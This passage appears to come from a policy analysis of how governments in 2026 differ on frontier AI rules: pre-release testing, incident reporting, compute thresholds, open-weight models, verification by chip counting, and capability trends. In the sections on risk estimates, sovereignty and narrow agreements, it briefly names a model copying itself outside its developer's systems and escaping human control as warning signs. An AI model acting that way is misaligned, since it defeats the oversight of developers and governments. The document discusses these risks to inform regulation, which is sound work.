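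By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. If Congress passed it, the United States would have a stricter rule than the EU, which requires no such approval.

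The autumn declarations show how easily a duty can become optional. The September call makes testing "mandatory", but only under protocols that companies write for themselves. In the Dutch government's version of the Paris Declaration, the signatories as a whole commit to complying with national safety standards "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the companies that develop the models promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate".

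### The other measures

Incident reporting varies in much the same way. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should share information "as appropriate" while respecting intellectual property. The law in the EU, California and New York requires them to report incidents. In Paris, the signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but specified no deadlines or procedures.

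Governments use different kinds of capability thresholds, and set them at different levels. The EU and California publish thresholds for training compute. The federal order directs officials to develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count. The leaders who signed the September call want states to meet when models cross capability thresholds, but they did not propose any thresholds.

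| Measure | Hiroshima code | EU rules | United States | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers "should" test | Legal duty to evaluate | Voluntary in the federal order, with growing pressure in practice | "Mandatory" in companies' own protocols | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incident reporting | Share "as appropriate" | Legal duty to tell the AI Office | Legal deadlines in California and New York | Governments should share reports | General commitment, with no deadlines or procedures |
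| Threshold | None | 10^25 FLOP, or individual designation | Classified hacking test; 10^26 FLOP in California | Mentioned but not set | None |
| Outside access | Outside testing, with no right of access | Commission can demand code and weights | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days | "Sufficient access" for evaluators | Consistent with "existing practices" |

The EU and the US are closer on these measures than their officials' speeches suggest, since both can in practice keep a model off the market. They differ more on who decides and whether outsiders can read the rules. Governments with similar aims also disagree over definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks, describes an emerging consensus on the broad outline of regulation. It also warns that disputes over definitions and scope have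 often been significant obstacles to legislation.

### Different estimates of the risk

A government that thinks a disaster is unlikely sees a compulsory test mainly as a delay. As in the two-state example, it may not believe there is a problem for common rules to solve.

Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, so both worried and relaxed governments can find serious researchers who support their view. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if developers built AI that outperformed people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower probability.

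Governments also worry about different dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Because the order's threshold measures only hacking ability, a model poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. The specialists who met Tanner and colleagues said Chinese law already uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international scientific reports. But they disagreed on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking.

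One remedy is a conditional commitment, in which governments agree now on what they will do if a specified warning sign appears, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's systems. A sceptical government can readily sign because it expects never to have to act. But someone has to declare that the sign has appeared, and by then a government with a leading developer may have a strong incentive to dispute it. Ministers have also found it hard to agree on the signs, although they promised in Seoul to prepare proposals on risk thresholds.

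### Sovereignty and legal tradition

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimate of the risk. American officials do not want a foreign body to have authority over American companies, and they dislike foreign laws that have a similar effect. In April 2026, according to Nextgov, Jacob Helberg of the State Department told an audience in Brussels that Europe's rules were driving American companies away. He warned that Europe was falling behind in technology and would need years to catch up.

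Legal systems also give officials different tools. EU law lets the European Commission demand a model's weights. An American president generally needs Congress to impose a new licence on a whole industry, which is one reason the federal framework is voluntary on paper. Japanese ministries have relied on guidance that companies usually follow. China began by regulating online content, and the World Internet Conference report cites its rules on safety assessments and labels for AI-generated material. Officials prefer international rules that resemble what they already do, because they can apply them without having to fight for a new law in parliament.

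Mutual recognition is the usual answer. For example, the EU could accept an American test report on hacking so the developer would not have to repeat the test. California and New York have set a small domestic precedent by coordinating their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

However, recognizing foreign tests works only where both sides test for similar risks. The Commission could not learn from a report on hacking whether a model might escape human control, which European rules also cover. The Commission would also have to see the report and trust the people who wrote it. A regulator that accepted a poor foreign test would still have to answer to its own public if the model caused harm.

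### Fear of losing to rivals

The American order begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and commits the country to protecting its "global AI dominance". Officials who think this way will judge a safety measure partly by whether China has to follow it too.

Countries without a leading developer worry instead about losing access to the best models. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, wanted reassurance after the US government held back one of Anthropic's models. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined the coalition in June 2026. Three months later, their leaders (for the EU, the president of the Commission) backed the call for control of frontier models. They apparently saw no contradiction between the two, but a government that needs American models has to be careful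 how hard it presses Washington on safety.

Narrow agreements avoid much of this difficulty. Two rivals can agree to warn each other about an escaped model because neither gains much from the other's ignorance in an emergency. The specialists who met Tanner and colleagues expected little from the UN unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, and suggested reporting systemic risks in the financial sector as one. But such agreements are easy to reach partly because they do not restrict competition. For example, a warning after an accident does not slow the training run that caused it. Narrow agreements may build enough trust for a broader one, but that would take time.

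### Commercial and security secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep their training methods and model weights secret. A competitor could save years of work by copying a training method, and a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without safeguards. Governments also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If officials published a test of a model's hacking ability, developers could train a model to score well below the threshold, and attackers might learn which skills were worth having.

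Secrecy makes common rules difficult, because a government cannot adopt or assess a threshold it has never seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the American framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to every country that hopes to test an American model.

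The secrecy also helps the largest companies. Officials showed the framework to some developers in advance but mostly left out those that work on open models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller rival has to guess what they require. A coalition from the American left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

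Several specialists in Tanner and colleagues' account complained that outsiders could see little of how developers manage risk beyond what developers choose to publish. They suggested separating what the public should know from what only qualified institutions should see. This is sensible and would suit a country with a testing institute that developers trust. A country without one would have to rely on another government's summary and would still be unable to check a model itself.

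### Military exemptions

Almost every framework excludes military uses in some form, including the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's two AI bodies. The leaders' September call, in the version published by Finland's president, says that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. That applies to armies too, but adds no new restriction.

Governments accept these gaps because they would otherwise lose signatories. A state that keeps its military capabilities secret will not let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. The exemption becomes more serious when the army and the public use the same model. A developer might promise under a civil framework to prevent certain uses that a defence ministry later wants. Tanner and colleagues report that on 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly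 limit how the government uses their products. An American developer that keeps strict limits for every customer may therefore lose the government, a large customer.

A second danger is that a government could shield a civil project from the rules by calling it military. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by exempting only systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so it still covers a model that the developer also sells to hospitals. An international agreement on training would need a similar rule and someone to check compliance.

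The most common proposal is separate agreements on particular military uses of AI. The best example is the understanding between the United States and China that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It deals with one of the worst possible failures without requiring either side to describe its other systems. But neither side can check that the other complies, and the understanding does not cover the training of models that armies might use.

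### Open-weight models

An agreement that covers only closed models may gain very little time. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

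Suppose a closed model has a dangerous new ability and safeguards that work perfectly. If the average lag applied, anyone could download a comparable model about three months later and remove its safeguards. The 30 days in the American order are about a third of that time. The lag for a particular ability may be longer or shorter, and Raschka's comparison leaves out the unreleased models that leading companies use internally. Still, governments cannot assume that safeguards on closed models will keep an ability out of circulation for years.

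A short delay is still useful. Under the American order, the government and developers can choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive a model early and use it to strengthen their defences. A hospital that repairs its software within three months is safer when the open model is released. The delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons, because the human body cannot be patched like software.

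Governments disagree about open models partly because they benefit from them in different ways. Specialists who met Tanner and colleagues said that several companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are harder to get or more expensive. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would therefore deprive China of a source of influence and poorer countries of a cheap alternative, while American companies that sell closed models would face less competition. An American proposal for such a ban would look self-interested even if the safety argument were sound.

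Testing before release is the least controversial remedy, since the developer can still cancel the release. The specialists also noticed that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, had begun to release some models in stages, which would give testers more time. They also suggested that the United States and China cooperate on responses to incidents involving open-weight models. The weakness of all these measures is that they need nearly every capable developer to take part, because a single release makes a model permanently available and an emergency response cannot recall the copies.

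### Weak evaluation science

Governments that want to rely on AI tests do not yet have fully reliable ones. When three institutes gave the same model the same reading test in 2024, they got clearly different scores because they used different instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists whole-system evaluation, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure facilities for evaluators among the subjects that need more research. A legislator who wants to make a test compulsory has to decide whether to wait for that research.

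Sceptical governments can cite the weakness of safety tests as a reason to delay, while cautious ones can cite it as a reason to demand more tests. Both positions are reasonable, because a poor test may hold back a safe model or officially certify a dangerous one.

The obvious remedy is for standards bodies to agree on methods. Europe's standards organisations approved the first standard from their joint AI committee in 2026, and Tanner and colleagues' specialists counted the approval among the summer's successes. By then, delays in the standards had already helped persuade the EU to postpone part of its law. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want the industry to lead on standards, with governments overseeing the work. The companies argue that industry practice changes quickly and that shared rules could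 prevent a race to the bottom.

AI companies have most of the expertise, so standards written without them would probably be worse. But each company has an incentive to favor standards it can already meet. Government oversight would help only if officials knew enough to notice when companies had left out requirements to suit themselves.

Standards could also divide along political lines. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and resources. The network of testing institutes founded by the United States has no Chinese member. Specialists consulted by Tanner and colleagues thought the two countries might adopt separate standards for AI agents. A developer would then need two sets of tests, and neither government would have much reason to trust the other's results.

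### What verification can and cannot check

The word "verification" can cause confusion. The Singapore Consensus uses it to mean checking that a system works as specified, whereas diplomats usually mean checking that another party has kept a promise. A system could pass every technical check even though its developer had secretly broken an international limit on training.

Anyone can already check whether a company has published a report it promised, and journalists can compare the report with the company's conduct. But publication alone proves little about the company's safety work. The OECD estimates that its voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete, so a company with a serious safety programme and one that did little beyond filling in the form could both publish answers.

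Inspectors can visit a data centre, interview staff and examine records, but only at sites they know about. Governments can look for other sites by tracing chip sales, monitoring electricity use and encouraging whistleblowers, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

Counting chips is useful because large training runs need so many. Assume for illustration that one high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) would need:

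10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

A state would find it hard to buy, power and hide that many chips. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose are harder to police. They would allow up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. On the same assumption, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which training would be illegal, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer would need approval. Counting chips can therefore rule out a large secret project much more easily than a small one.

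Counting chips also doesn't show how they are being used. The same 29,000 chips could train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that could distinguish between these uses, but engineers still have to develop them. Until then, Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably need continuous physical access, which few governments would grant to a rival. It is even harder to check whether a developer has deleted every copy of a model or whether researchers are keeping a better algorithm secret.

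Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their full agreement in stages. Governments could begin with the checks that already work and add stricter limits as the technology improves. This is more realistic than starting with inspectors in every data centre. The main drawback is that the checks that would reassure a suspicious rival come last. Until then, each side has to accept that the other could be cheating, or keep racing in case it is.

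### Diplomacy and the pace of AI

The evaluator METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The G20 summit in Manchester, where the British government hopes to agree its compact, is about 12 months after METR's estimate. If the trend held, the increase by then would be:

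2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models had reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, so a tenfold rise would bring them to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even the UN panel's slower range, a doubling every four to seven months, would multiply the figure by three to eight in a year. These estimates mostly concern software tasks, and danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to how long a model can work.

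The trend still makes it difficult to negotiate a fixed threshold. If diplomats began work in late November 2026 on a rule for models that could complete a 40-hour task, models would pass that level in about two months at METR's rate, long before the leaders met to sign the text. The diplomats could choose a much higher threshold, but they would be guessing about the dangers of a system nobody had built.

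One response is to phase in commitments, with governments sharing incident reports at once, agreeing on common tests within six months, and leaving limits on training until later. They could also let a technical body update the thresholds, so that they did not have to renegotiate the whole agreement. The EU gave the Commission this power, but the Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. Officials also need the staff and political support to use such a power. Phasing also delays the most controversial measures until models are more capable and companies have more to lose.

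Several specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion preferred continuous assessment to a single test before release. Continuous assessment suits a technology that developers keep modifying, and it would reveal problems that appear only in use. But evaluators would need permanent access to models, and most governments have not secured access even for a single test.

### Evidence and conflicts of interest

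One way to tell whether a dispute is about evidence is to ask each government what finding would change its mind. Researchers could then settle some technical disagreements by measuring how long a required test delays a release, whether a compute threshold identifies the most dangerous models, and how soon open models acquire a given ability. Two governments that distrusted each other could run the same experiment separately and compare the results.

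The size of the catastrophic risk is harder to settle. Better tests and honest incident reports would narrow the range of estimates, but the UN panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Governments must therefore also decide how cautious to be while the risk is uncertain. That is a political judgement, and two governments with the same evidence could reasonably differ.

Some disagreements between governments are conflicts of interest that scientific evidence cannot resolve. The United States will want to keep its lead, and China will oppose export controls. Armies will want freedom of action however good the tests become. A country that lacks computing power can understand the science and still ask for computing power before safety rules. Governments can resolve these conflicts only through bargaining, for example by offering access to models or chips in return for accepting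 inspections.

A developer that refuses access to its model on security grounds may have a valid concern, or may be hiding poor test results. A trusted evaluator could often find out which by examining the model in a secure facility, but only if the developer allows it. Governments that want to settle their disputes with evidence will therefore first have to win a dispute about access, in which the companies and their home governments have their own interests.
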